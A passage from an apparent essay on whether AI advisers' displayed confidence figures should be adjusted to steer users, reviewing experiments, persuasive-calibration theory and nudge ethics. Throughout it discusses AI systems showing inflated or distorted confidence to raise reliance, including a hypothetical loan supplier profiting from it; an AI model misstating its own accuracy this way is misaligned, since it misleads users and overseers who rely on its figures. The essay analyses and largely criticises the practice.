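The correction does make people's decisions follow the system more closely, but it is less clear whether it does so by undoing a misreading. A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, because an Econ's ratings need not track the probability smoothly. Nizri and colleagues mention a couple who would move their wedding indoors at a 30% chance of rain. The couple might give the same rating at 40% as at 90% without making any mistake. The correction also widens the range of the figures, so that 20% to 80% becomes roughly 13% to 94%. People whose ratings are somewhat inconsistent will tend to track a wide range more closely than a narrow one, whether or not they weigh probabilities badly.

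The result for trust fits the view that the correction works as information. Someone who trusts two forecasters equally will be more inclined to cancel a picnic when one announces a 94% chance of rain than when the other announces 80%. The results from the random version fit this view too. Its participants saw figures like those in the corrected version, but their ratings followed the figures less when the outcomes didn't match them. They were treating the numbers as claims that experience could support or undermine, as an Econ would.

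### Weights and beliefs

A deeper problem with the reply is that the weights in prospect theory describe how much a probability counts in a choice, not what people believe. With γ at 0.61, an 80% chance of rain gets a weight of 61% and the 20% chance of dry weather gets 26%, for a total of 87%. Nobody who thinks about it believes there is a 13% chance of neither. A person can understand that rain will fall on eight such days in ten and still give that fact too little weight in deciding what to do.

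Li and Steyvers asked participants to judge whether an AI was right, which measures something closer to a belief. These participants initially took a stated 80% to mean about 83%. People like them would need no correction to their beliefs, yet a designer following prospect theory would show them 91% or 95%. That would replace a nearly accurate belief with one that puts the AI's error rate at less than half its true value. This makes the prospect-theory display more like the inflated fuel label, which gets buyers to act on savings they already understand, than like a translation for someone who misunderstands the figure.

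The corrected figure also depends on which outcome the designer reports. If the chance of rain is 80%, the correction at γ = 0.61 shows 95%. If the system instead reports the 20% chance of dry weather, the correction shows 12%, which implies an 88% chance of rain. An Econ who saw both would think the two forecasts were inconsistent. Calibrated figures don't have this problem, because the calibrated chances of rain and dry weather add up to 100%.

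If a clinician really does think that 80% means 70%, a designer who has measured that belief can still say, with some justification, that an adjusted display conveys the right information. But the strongest published attempt to offset a known distortion corrects for one in decisions rather than in beliefs, and it does so by changing the information.

### The Weather Channel's rain forecasts

The public was seeing altered probabilities long before AI advisers were widely used. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 169,163 of the American broadcaster's online rain forecasts, for 42 places over 14 months, with the weather that followed. Short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but low ones were not. The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained 5.5% of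 the time.

It is unclear whether anyone intended this. Bickel and Kim suggest that it may have been a by-product of the forecasters' tools. Staff changed a description, say from partly cloudy to "isolated thunder", and a program then chose probabilities to match. But the forecaster Nate Silver, in a passage on Econlib, describes the rain bias as deliberate. People blame a forecaster for a ruined picnic and treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus, so overstating rain is good business. A Dr. Rose at the Weather Channel told Silver that if the forecast "has zero bias in precipitation, we'd probably be in trouble". Both explanations could be true, since a company may have little reason to fix a tool whose errors benefit it.

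In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) studied almost 13 million forecasts from three providers and concluded that their results confirmed the earlier ones. The study did not include same-day forecasts, and the overall tilt towards rain was uneven. On average, The Weather Channel's next-day figures were 3.2 points too high in the cooler half of the year and 0.6 points too high in the warmer half, while its forecasts for three to seven days ahead were too low.

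The 20% forecasts, as a precedent, count against calling the adjusted display a nudge, because they would change what an Econ does. An Econ who cancels a picnic whenever the forecast chance of rain reaches 15% would cancel on days when the real chance was about 5%. Prospect theory holds that people already give a 20% chance too much weight, so a designer who wanted to offset that distortion would show a lower figure. Raising 5% to 20% pushed people further in the direction of their known bias. Bickel and Kim's remedy was to tell the public. Their paper notes which forecasts people could take at face value and which needed adjustment, and an Econ who had read it would have treated the 20% as 5.5%.

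### Whether calibration is a neutral starting point

The argument that an altered probability is changed information seems to depend on treating the calibrated figure as the unaltered one. A defender of the adjustment can reply that showing a calibrated figure is also a choice, and that a designer can make it with its effect in mind.

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 50 with a real confidence of 90% and 50 with a real confidence of 50%, and both figures are calibrated. Users follow any answer displayed with confidence above 65%, so they follow the first 50. The designer then displays 70% beside all 100 answers. The new display is also perfectly calibrated, because 45 of the first 50 answers and 25 of the other 50 are right, which makes 70 out of 100. Users now follow all 100 answers, so the designer has doubled reliance while keeping the display calibrated.

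Users do worse with the uniform display. If they are right 65% of the time on their own, they get 77 or 78 answers right with the detailed display (45 from the AI and about 32 of their own) and 70 with the uniform one. The uniform display lacks what forecasters call sharpness, which is how far the figures separate the likely cases from the unlikely ones.

Clinicians who follow the AI only when it shows at least 75% would follow none of its answers under the uniform 70% display. But the designer can merge only some of the answers, combining the 50 strong ones with 30 of the weak ones. Of those 80, 45 strong and 15 weak answers are right, which is exactly 75%. The screen then shows 75% on 80 answers and 50% on the other 20. Both figures are calibrated, and clinicians follow 80 answers instead of the 50 they followed with the detailed display. Economists call this kind of problem Bayesian persuasion.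 One party chooses what information to release and can influence the result even though the other interprets that information correctly.

The example shows that calibration is not neutral, but calibration doesn't make an altered probability a nudge. An Econ who saw only the merged figures would also follow the 80 answers, even after learning how the designer had merged them, because 75% would still be the best available estimate for each. Merging withholds information and inflating changes it, and neither passes the Econ test. Calibration does guarantee that answers shown at 75% are right 75% of the time, so the clinician who follows those 80 answers is right on 60 of them.

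### Steering with a small calibration error

Real systems are never perfectly calibrated, so people who check them have to tolerate some error. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) models how a designer whose interests differ from the user's would exploit that tolerance. The user treats each displayed probability as accurate and chooses the best action on that basis. The designer benefits from some actions more than others and can distort the probabilities as long as the expected calibration error stays within a fixed limit.

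Feng and Tang treat any such display as the result of two steps. The designer starts from a perfectly calibrated display, which may already merge cases as in the example above, and then distorts it within the permitted error. They derive the best display for a designer whose payoff depends only on the action the displayed figure leads to. When that figure is the probability of some event, the best display overstates high probabilities, understates low ones, and is exactly calibrated in between. Plotted against the displayed figures, the designer's payoffs form a straight line at each end, and the two lines are equally steep. Their steepness measures how much the designer gains from a little more permitted error.

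The designer can get clinicians to follow all 100 answers by showing 75% on each when the true rate is 70%, which is a calibration error of 0.05. The plain advice in the Stanford experiment had an error of 0.074, and the raw networks in the Nizri experiment had errors of 0.089 for rain and 0.064 for loans. A distortion that doubles reliance can therefore be smaller than the error that ordinary systems have by accident.

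Feng and Tang also cite a reason to value calibration despite this. People who take displayed figures at face value lose little if the calibration error is small. But this limits only the loss from believing the figure, not the loss from information the figure leaves out. A clinician who is right 75% of the time and follows all 100 answers gets 70 right, five fewer than by ignoring the AI, which matches the calibration error of 0.05. With the detailed display, the same clinician would have followed the 50 strong answers, kept their own judgement on the rest, and got 82 or 83 right.

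The shape Feng and Tang derive also resembles the errors found in ordinary neural networks, whose probabilities are often too extreme at both ends of the scale. Feng and Tang suggest that their result may explain these errors if the network's training objective is treated as the designer's interests.

### Calibrating to the user's own confidence

If designers can choose among many calibrated displays, they can choose one that helps the user more than the usual one does. The Stanford experiment left open why people sometimes decide better with uncalibrated figures. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez answer that calibrated figures can mislead even a rational user, because they are accurate on average rather than separately for the cases in which that user is sure or unsure.

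Their rational user follows one principle. If the AI's confidence and the user's own confidence that a patient has a disease both stay the same or go up, the user should be no less willing to treat. An invented set of 200 patients shows how this can go wrong. Each cell gives the number of patients who have the disease.

| | AI shows 60% | AI shows 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician doubtful | 35 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
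| Clinician fairly sure | 25 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Suppose an AI's estimates of disease are perfectly calibrated, so 60 of the 100 patients marked 60% have the disease, as do 80 of the 100 marked 80%. The clinician's confidence is also informative, with 65 cases among the patients they doubt are ill and 75 among the others. If treatment is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 65%, the clinician should treat the patients in this first group marked 60%, of whom 70% are ill, but not those marked 80%, of whom 60% are ill. No sensible person would discover this rule, because it requires treating the patients with the lower displayed probability and not those with the higher one. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations where no user who acts more readily on higher confidence can make the best decisions.

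The remedy is to calibrate the AI separately at each level of the clinician's own confidence. In the example, the screen would show 70% and 60% for the two doubtful groups and 50% and 100% for the others. The clinician would then be right to treat anyone above 65%. Computer scientists call calibration within many groups at once multicalibration, and developed it to make predictions fair across groups of people. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that applying it to levels of user confidence is enough to remove the contradictions. If the calibration is only approximate, the best sensible rule falls short of the ideal, but the shortfall shrinks with the calibration error. In data from four tasks, they also found that people made better decisions where the AI's figures happened to fit their confidence in this way. The tasks may differ in other respects, so this supports the theory but does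 not test the remedy directly.

The method asks the clinician to record a confidence level before the AI's figure appears, so two clinicians may see different figures for the same scan. Both figures would match the AI's record, because each describes how often the AI is right on cases where clinicians report that level of confidence. The display could change people's reliance a great deal, and an Econ would respond to it as readily as anyone else, since it contains more information than the usual figure. A clinician who reads every percentage ten points too low would still do so, even though the figure fits the case better.

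## Whether adjusted confidence improves decisions, and for whom

The main argument for showing the clinician 90% instead of 80% is that more patients get the right diagnosis. The Stanford experiment supports this argument, but under conditions that favoured the adjustment. Other researchers have since tried a weaker adviser, warned people about the distortion, let them learn from results, and tested them after taking the AI away. Their findings differ from the Stanford result and from one another.

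### A shift of ten points

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested nearly the same change that the clinician's designer makes. (They later retitled the paper *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*.) Participants identified the city in photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco, and got 65.1% right on their own. They then saw the answer of a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, along with a confidence figure, and could change their own answer.

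The groups differed only in the confidence figures they saw, which averaged 60%, 70% or 80%. The AI's actual accuracy was 70%. Individual figures fell within 15 points of each group's average. The first experiment had 126 participants, 42 in each group. They practised on 10 photographs, then answered 30 more, and never learned which answers were right.

| Average confidence shown | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Gain in accuracy |
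|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29.6% | 16.7% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 28.2% | 27.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 41.3% | 26.8% | 7.2 points |

The rates for right answers look low probably because many participants had already chosen the right city.

In this experiment, participants who saw inflated confidence figures switched to the AI's wrong advice 13 percentage points more often than those who saw accurate figures, but to its right advice no more often, whereas defenders of inflated displays expect people to accept more of both, for a net gain. The participants who saw inflated figures still did better than they would have without an AI, but they lost about two fifths of the benefit.

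Only 26% of the people who saw inflated confidence figures recognised that the AI was overconfident, and they trusted it about as much as the people who saw accurate figures did. A designer who surveyed users about their trust would therefore not have detected the problem.

The AI in this experiment was about five points better than people working alone, as in the clinician's case. But participants who saw accurate figures followed the AI on some photographs and overruled it on others, with some skill. If they started near 65%, their gain of 11.9 points took them to about 77%, well above the AI's own 70%. Pushing participants towards the AI's answers made them less selective.

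### Telling people about the distortion

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues repeated the test with 126 new participants. Before the practice round, participants were told whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, with an example of what this meant. They also got feedback on each practice photograph and, at the end of the round, overall scores for the AI and themselves.

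With disclosure, 74% of the group shown overconfident figures recognised that the figures were overconfident. This group switched to wrong advice less often than the uninformed group (32% of the time instead of 41%), but it also switched to right advice less often (20% instead of 27%). Its accuracy rose by 8.0 points, which is not reliably different from the 7.2-point gain without disclosure. The group shown accurate figures gained 12.5 points.

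Disclosure seems to have made people doubt the AI's answers as well as its confidence. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the overconfident AI's predictions was 5.2 in the first experiment and 4.4 in the second, although the AI was right equally often in both. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge computers by the standards they apply to each other, and that overconfidence in a person can look like arrogance.

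The result counts against keeping the adjustment and simply disclosing it. But participants were told only the direction of the distortion, and their example described an AI that states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A hospital could give its clinicians more usable information by publishing an exact conversion table. The comparison between the two experiments is also weaker than the comparisons within each, because Li and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two experiments.

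Li and colleagues regard calibrated confidence as the fundamental remedy. They leave open whether well-intentioned developers should be free to adjust confidence, and they call for wide discussion and an industry standard.

### Confident mistakes and hesitant right answers

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, report a larger difference between good and bad confidence signals. Each of their 184 participants answered 20 difficult logic puzzles, saw a simulated AI's answers, and could then change their own. The AI was right on 10 of the 20, while people in a pilot study had been right on about 26%. Each of the AI's answers came with a phrase expressing high, moderate or slight confidence.

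On eight puzzles the AI's confidence phrase matched the result, so the AI was either right and highly confident or wrong and only slightly confident. On seven the phrase was misleading, because the AI was highly confident in a wrong answer or only slightly confident in a right one. The AI was moderately confident on the other five. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 points on the eight matching puzzles and by 2 points on the seven misleading ones, where the margin of error includes zero.

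Fregosi and colleagues reported their results as odds, which are converted to percentages here. When participants were right and the AI was wrong, about 12% abandoned their answer if the AI was slightly confident and 32% if it was highly confident. When participants were wrong and the AI was right, about 14% corrected themselves if the AI was slightly confident and 65% if it was highly confident. People respond to stated confidence whether or not the AI is right.

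This doesn't show that raising every confidence figure would make people's decisions worse. In the seven misleading puzzles, the AI's confidence was high for a wrong answer or low for a right one, whereas a uniform increase would still give strong answers higher figures than weak ones. Even a well-calibrated AI gives some wrong answers with high confidence.

The same rates can even support the inflated display, because when people are far worse than the AI, almost anything that makes them follow it helps. Suppose people are right on 26% of puzzles and the AI on 50%, independently of each other. On 100 puzzles, only the AI would be right on 37 and only the people on 13. If the AI showed high confidence on every puzzle, people would gain about 24 right answers and lose about 4, for a net gain of 20. If its confidence always matched whether it was right, the net gain would be about 22. This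 calculation is rough, but it fits the Stanford side experiment, where uniformly high confidence did as well as the fitted curve.

Fregosi and colleagues describe their findings as "in partial contrast" to the Stanford result. They accept that distorted confidence may be a useful nudge in simple settings, but warn that it can harm decisions when users cannot see that it doesn't match the AI's accuracy. Users' opinions are again a poor guide. On a four-point scale, participants rated the usefulness of highly confident advice at 2.48 on average and slightly confident advice at 1.87, while the ratings for well matched and misleading confidence were much closer, at 2.21 and 2.09. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the experiment, including a fixed order of puzzles, which could confuse the effect of confidence with the difficulty of particular questions.

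### Learning from results

Li and Steyvers studied whether people can correct a distorted confidence signal by themselves. An AI that was right half the time said which colour had the most dots in a short animation. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could judge the AI only by learning how its confidence related to the feedback.

People adapted well when the AI consistently overstated or understated its confidence. The group with the overconfident AI caught up with the group whose AI was better calibrated, and the group with the underconfident AI improved from 62% accuracy in the first ten trials to 88% in the last ten. A fourth group saw a reversed signal, in which high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Their accuracy rose from 42% to only 69%, and 44% of them still scored 60% or lower late in the session, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other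 groups.

An adjustment to displayed confidence can last when it corrects a clinician's misreading of the figures, but feedback will gradually undo its effect when the adjustment offsets some other mistake, such as overconfidence. If an AI displays 90% when it is right 80% of the time, a clinician who reads figures ten points too low will take the 90% to mean 80%. The results will confirm that reading, so the clinician has no reason to change it. An overconfident clinician will take the 90% at face value until feedback shows that it means 80%. If they still believe they are right 85% of the time, they will go back to overruling the AI.

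A designer who wanted to keep the overconfident clinician following the AI would have to raise the figures again. With α at 1 in the Stanford formula, raising β by another 0.8 changes the figure displayed for a real 80% from 90% to 95%, and a second increase of 0.8 changes it to 98%. By then no answer would appear below 92%, so a display in whole percentages would have only nine values for every case from a near guess to a near certainty.

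Participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment learned to correct for much of the AI's overconfidence, but not all of it. The AI was more likely right than wrong only when it stated more than 75% confidence. Based on the average values from the study's model, participants still treated about 66% as even odds at the end. They learned this much in one short session, with immediate feedback on every trial and no opinion of their own to defend. A clinician who hears about some outcomes months later, and never hears about many others, would learn more slowly.

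Learning that an AI overstates its confidence can also reduce people's trust in it more than is warranted. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people bet up to ten cents on whether a simulated AI was right about each of 60 invented questions. One group saw reasonable confidence figures throughout. Another saw reasonable figures for ten questions, then five questions in a row on which the AI was confident and wrong, then reasonable figures for the last 45.

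After seeing the five mistakes, the second group bet about 5 cents a question, while the group that had seen none bet 7 cents. The second group was also worse at judging when the AI was right, and it earned about 4.0 cents a question instead of 5.2. By the end of the session, its judgement of the AI had largely recovered, but its bets were still low. A third group, which instead saw five right answers given with low confidence, lost less trust and earned 4.2 cents a question.

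Dhuliawala and colleagues think their results do not contradict the Stanford experiment, because Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study how people react over time. Five confident mistakes in a row is a severe test, since an AI that is right 80% of the time would make five consecutive errors in about one of every 3,000 runs of five answers. But a clinician who gets feedback will see 20 wrong answers marked 90% in every 100 scans, twice as many as that figure implies, and the resulting loss of trust could extend to answers where trust is warranted.

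If the adjustment is fixed, people can at least still learn how to use the displayed confidence. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, worked out how hard it is to learn the best use of an AI's confidence through repeated decisions. They measured this difficulty as regret, the total amount by which a learner's decisions fall short of those of someone who knew the best rule from the start.

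Suppose a clinician has four levels of confidence in their own view and the AI has ten. In general, the clinician has 40 combinations to learn about, and their regret over T decisions can grow at least in proportion to √(40·T). But if a patient's chance of having the disease never falls when either confidence rises, the clinician needs to learn only four thresholds, one for each level of their own confidence. The regret then grows no faster than √(4·T·log T), however many levels the AI uses.

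The Stanford formula keeps the figures in order, so it preserves this simpler structure, and the clinician only has to learn new thresholds. But the thresholds move whenever the designer changes the formula, and the clinician has to learn them again. These results are about learning algorithms, and people may learn less efficiently.

### After the AI is gone

Most experiments score people while the AI is helping them. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment that tested them afterwards. In it, 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They made 100 judgements, learning the truth after each one, then 100 more, seeing an AI's prediction after each one, and finally 180 without feedback or AI.

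The AI was a neural network that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious because the network had learned from human estimates. Another group saw recalibrated probabilities, which matched the network's accuracy, so they were close to 0% or 100% on most images. A third group saw only the word "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the cautious display improved people's own calibration, measured as the average squared gap between the probabilities they gave and how often they were right. This average fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group with the cautious display and hardly changed in the others. The typical gap in the cautious group shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20. At the start, all three groups had chosen extreme probabilities far too often, and the cautious AI gave people an example closer to the uncertainty they should have had.

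Participants' accuracy in telling the cells apart rose by three or four points from about 70% in every group, with no reliable difference between groups. Further analysis found no sign that they had learned which cells to be less sure about. They had copied the AI's general level of caution, which would probably not have helped if they had already been too cautious.

This result points in the opposite direction from the Stanford one. Raising a good adviser's displayed confidence can improve people's immediate decisions, but lowering it can help them learn to judge their own certainty better. A hospital that uses the same system to train junior doctors and to treat patients might need a different display for each.

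The finding is a poor argument for secretly adjusting confidence in either direction. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cautions, "This does not license covertly misreporting model uncertainty." It says that the calibrated probability should remain available and accurately disclosed, and that the purpose of any figure teachers alter for learning should be stated. The experiment also covered only one AI and one task, and tested people in the same session, so the improvement may not last.

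Other work suggests that people can also learn from displays that aren't cautious. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an earlier experiment on cancer diagnosis, gave some novices AI help during training. It reports that these novices were later better calibrated when working alone, and better at distinguishing the AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones.

An inflated display could make people too sure of themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI that was right 80% of the time and about 80% confident on average, and then 40 more alone. Their confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's while they worked with it and stayed closer to it afterwards, but their accuracy without the AI stayed at about 64%. The effect was weaker for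 people who learned after each question whether they had been right.

If an AI shows 90% confidence, people's own confidence could rise towards that figure. That could defeat the purpose of the adjustment, since people who are surer of themselves are less likely to accept advice that contradicts them. A clinician might come to trust both the AI and their own judgement more, and overrule the AI as often as before.

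### Why the results differ

The size of the AI's advantage over its users explains much of the disagreement, but that advantage should be measured against how people perform with an honest display, not how they perform alone. In the Stanford experiment, people who saw the plain advice scored almost 15 points below it on paintings and 10 points below it on city photographs, so they could have gained a lot by following it more often. In the Singapore experiment with city photographs, people who saw accurate figures had probably already beaten the AI by about 7 points, so an inflated display could only pull them back towards the AI's lower score.

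*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this idea. Results in its model depend on how capable the AI is and how much its evidence overlaps with the person's. An ideal reasoner with both sources never does worse than with either alone, but real people may count evidence twice because they don't notice that the AI is also relying on it. Depending on the conditions in the model, the person and AI together, the person alone, or the AI alone may do best. A more capable AI can even make the team less accurate.

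Displaying higher confidence is most promising where the AI does best alone. But in those cases a hospital could also let the AI decide, or tell clinicians openly that it outperforms them. Where the person and the AI do best together, the person contributes something the AI lacks, and pushing the person towards the AI's answers risks losing it.

An honest display isn't certain to help either. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) note that people in an earlier experiment by Cao and colleagues benefited from seeing confidence scores whether or not the scores were calibrated. They think this is partly because of what only the human knows, such as what a doctor has learned from treating a patient for years. Calibrating the AI to the user's own confidence is meant to account for that knowledge. The Singapore result therefore shows only that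 shifting every figure up or down by ten points made that display worse, not that a calibrated display is always best.

The Stanford participants had no chance to learn how the displayed confidence was distorted, which is the condition in which an adjustment is most likely to work. People who get regular feedback can learn to discount the adjusted confidence, and seeing the AI make confident mistakes may leave them more wary of it than they should be.

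The direction of the shift determines which mistakes become more common. In the Singapore experiment, inflated figures led people to accept more wrong answers and deflated ones led them to reject more right answers. The two kinds of mistake did about equal harm, but users may not weigh them equally. Participants interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of chatbots, considered following wrong advice worse than missing right advice, which suggests that chatbots should err on the side of caution. But *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that in breast cancer diagnosis, low displayed confidence reduced people's trust in the AI and their agreement with it, and made diagnosis take longer.

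In some settings, adjusting the displayed confidence may have little effect on people's decisions. *AI, Take the Wheel*, a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

### Who gains and who loses

Adjusting displayed confidence can improve decisions on average while making some people's decisions worse, because people interpret the same figure differently. *When Should I Trust This?* reports that some chatbot users took a confidence score as the probability that the answer was right, others as the amount of agreement among sources, and others as a sign that the AI had already checked its answer. No single adjustment can correct all three readings.

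An invented example shows who can gain and who can lose when a designer adjusts an AI's displayed confidence. Each clinician in a group is right 75% of the time working alone. The AI is right 80% of the time on half of their cases and 70% of the time on the other half. An honest display would show these figures, but the designer raises each by ten points, to 90% and 80%. Some clinicians subtract ten points from any figure they see, and the rest take the figures at face value. All of them follow the AI whenever they think it is more accurate than they are.

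| Clinician | With the honest display | With the raised display | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts by ten points | Never follows the AI: 75% right | Follows it on the stronger half: 77.5% right | +2.5 points |
| Takes figures at face value | Follows it on the stronger half: 77.5% right | Always follows it: 75% right | −2.5 points |

With the honest display, clinicians who discount the AI's confidence read 80% and 70% as 70% and 60%, so they always rely on themselves. With the raised display, they arrive at the correct figures and follow the AI exactly where they should. Clinicians who take the figures at face value already do this with the honest display, and the raised one may lead them to follow the AI on cases where they are the better judge.

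If 80% of the clinicians are discounters, average accuracy rises from 75.5% to 77%. Among ten clinicians who each see 1,000 cases, the eight discounters together get 200 more cases right, and the other two together get 50 more wrong. Average accuracy doesn't change if the group is evenly split, and it falls if most clinicians take the figures at face value.

The clinicians who do worse with the raised display are those who understand probabilities correctly, and a short test of how people read the figures would identify them. Giving the raised display only to those who discount the figures would bring everyone to 77.5%, for an average gain of 2 points instead of 1.5. The loss is therefore hard to defend as necessary, at least where such a test is practical.

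The example favours the designer by assuming that most people discount the AI's stated confidence. Li and Steyvers's participants at first took a stated 70% to mean about 77%, according to the average starting values from the model. Clinicians like these would follow the AI on every case even with the honest display, and would be right 75% of the time. Raising the figures would not help them. Lowering each figure by ten points would increase their accuracy to 77.5%, because they would still follow the AI when it showed 70% but not when it showed 60%.

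Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed data on 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The AI raised their average accuracy only from 90.09% to 90.61%. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own gained more from the AI, as did those whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy.

The differences between radiologists are large compared with the average gain. If a typical radiologist gains 0.52 points, Martin's estimates imply a gain of about 1.7 points for one who is one standard deviation less accurate and one standard deviation better calibrated than average. They imply a loss of about 0.7 points for one who is one standard deviation more accurate and one standard deviation worse calibrated. These are associations, and Martin did not test what happens when a radiologist's calibration changes.

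Martin's results suggest that overconfident clinicians benefit less from an AI than equally skilled colleagues do. Inflating the AI's displayed confidence might make up some of that difference. But radiologists who already use the AI well would also see the inflated confidence, and many of them read X-rays accurately enough that following the AI more often could lead them to make more mistakes.

A designer could avoid the losses in the invented example by raising only the 80% figures, to 90%, and leaving the 70% figures alone. The discounters would then join the others in following the AI on the cases marked 90%, and everyone would be right 77.5% of the time overall. This works because all the clinicians in the example are right 75% of the time. Clinicians who are more accurate than the AI could still do worse by following it.

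## Whose ends the adjustment serves

Thaler and Sunstein's libertarian paternalism requires nudges to leave people better off "as judged by themselves". A display with adjusted confidence figures can therefore raise a hospital's average accuracy and still fail their test, if the clinicians don't see the change as a gain. They probably would see it as one, since they want the right diagnosis, but they may also want to know the AI's real record. The patients, the hospital and the company that supplies the AI also have ends of their own.

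### Better off, as judged by themselves

Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, describes welfare as the aim of nudging and people's own judgements as a good but imperfect test of it. The test is easy to apply to people who already know what they want. Luke, one of Sunstein's invented characters, has heart disease and sometimes forgets his pills, so he is glad of his doctor's text reminders. Ted wants to quit smoking but manages it only after the government puts graphic pictures on the packets. Both men would approve of the nudge before and after it happened.

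Thomas, who is unsure whether to have a risky operation, is a harder case. He has the operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. He is equally content either way and would approve of either nudge afterwards, so the doctor can't use his approval to choose between them. Sunstein accepts that in such cases designers have to look at welfare directly, or at what informed people tend to choose for themselves. The standard still rules out any nudge that people would regret.

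The economist Robert Sugden (2016) argued in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of "as judged by themselves". One covers many cases but does little to answer the charge of paternalism, while the other has real content but fits mainly people who admit to weak self-control. In *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, a reply to Sunstein, Sugden (2017) extended the story of Thomas. Shortly before the operation, Thomas reads a medical website that stresses the opposite risks, and he wishes he had refused. His judgement depends on which description he saw last, so it can't settle which description the doctor should have used.

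The clinician is better placed than Thomas, because a diagnosis is right or wrong however anyone describes it. In the original example, the clinician and the AI disagree on 35 scans in 100. A clinician who followed the AI on all 35 and later learned the outcomes would be glad of it for 20 patients and sorry for 15. Most clinicians would probably call that a gain overall.

The clinician's opinion of the method is less stable. Before the adjustment, a clinician would presumably ask for the AI's real figures. After a month with the adjusted ones, a clinician who didn't know about the change would probably be content, even if the display were making their decisions worse. (In the Singapore experiment, only about a quarter of the people who saw inflated confidence noticed it.) A clinician who learned everything might be glad that more patients got the right diagnosis and still object to the false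 figure. The standard easily accounts for the gladness, but it can account for the objection only if being treated honestly is part of what makes a person better off.

Sunstein would probably treat the display as paternalism about means, like a GPS device that finds a better route than the driver would. Sugden objects that if a GPS is paternalistic, then so are road atlases, car mechanics and chefs, and the word loses its meaning. People choose to use all of these. To find out whether people want help with self-control, he would look at how many use tools that restrain them, such as the "panic button" that locks online gamblers out of their accounts. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, people were locking about 3,000 accounts a week. A hospital could offer clinicians a setting that adjusts confidence figures to account for how they read them, and count how many turn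 it on. Clinicians who did would have endorsed the means as well as the end.

### When someone else gets the benefit

The clinician's display mainly benefits patients rather than the clinician, so strictly speaking it isn't paternalism. Neither is a display that steers a loan officer for the bank's benefit. Schmidt (2017) makes a similar point in *The Power to Nudge* about letters that encourage people to pay their tax by telling them how many others have already paid. These letters aren't paternalistic, because they benefit society.

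If the display isn't paternalistic, the as-judged-by-themselves standard can't justify it, and the designer needs another argument. In the clinician's case, the obvious argument is that patients have an interest in a correct diagnosis. In the loan officer's case, it might be that the employer has a right to decide how its staff work. But an employer can use that right openly by telling staff to follow the AI when its confidence is above a certain level, and employees can point to that instruction if a decision goes wrong. An adjusted display leads to many of the same decisions, but employees have to sign them as their own.

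A hypothetical bank shows how the interests of an AI's supplier and its user can conflict. The bank's AI gives calibrated probabilities that applicants will repay. The bank earns $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $4,000 when one defaults, so it breaks even if 80% repay, and its loan officer approves any application that shows at least 80%. The supplier earns a fee for each approved loan, so it uses the setting that turned the clinician's 80% into 90%, which also turns a real 70% into 84%. If the officer approves 100 applicants whose real probability is 70%, about 30 will default, and the bank will lose about $50,000 while the supplier collects 100 fees. The officer can't tell from the screen whether the adjustment was meant to help the bank.

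*The autonomous choice architect* (Mills and Sætra, 2022) defines a choice architect as whoever or whatever picks, from a set of possible designs, the one most likely to achieve a fixed objective. Software can do this, as when a social network selects which posts to show. Mills and Sætra distinguish the power of a nudge (the share of people who do what it encourages) from whether it leaves those people better off by their own standards. They argue that responsibility stays with the humans who build and control the software.

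The Stanford fitting procedure was a choice architect in this sense. Vodrahalli and colleagues set it to minimise people's errors, and it found the curve. If someone had set it to maximise approved loans, it would have searched in the same way for a curve that did that.

### Withholding information and altering it

The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term "epistemic paternalism" in 1991, and his best-known example of controlling people's information for the sake of accuracy is the law of evidence. American courts often keep a defendant's earlier crimes from the jurors, because jurors might give them too much weight. To get a more accurate verdict, the judge overrides the jurors' own view of what they need to know. As with the clinician, the main beneficiary is someone else, here the defendant.

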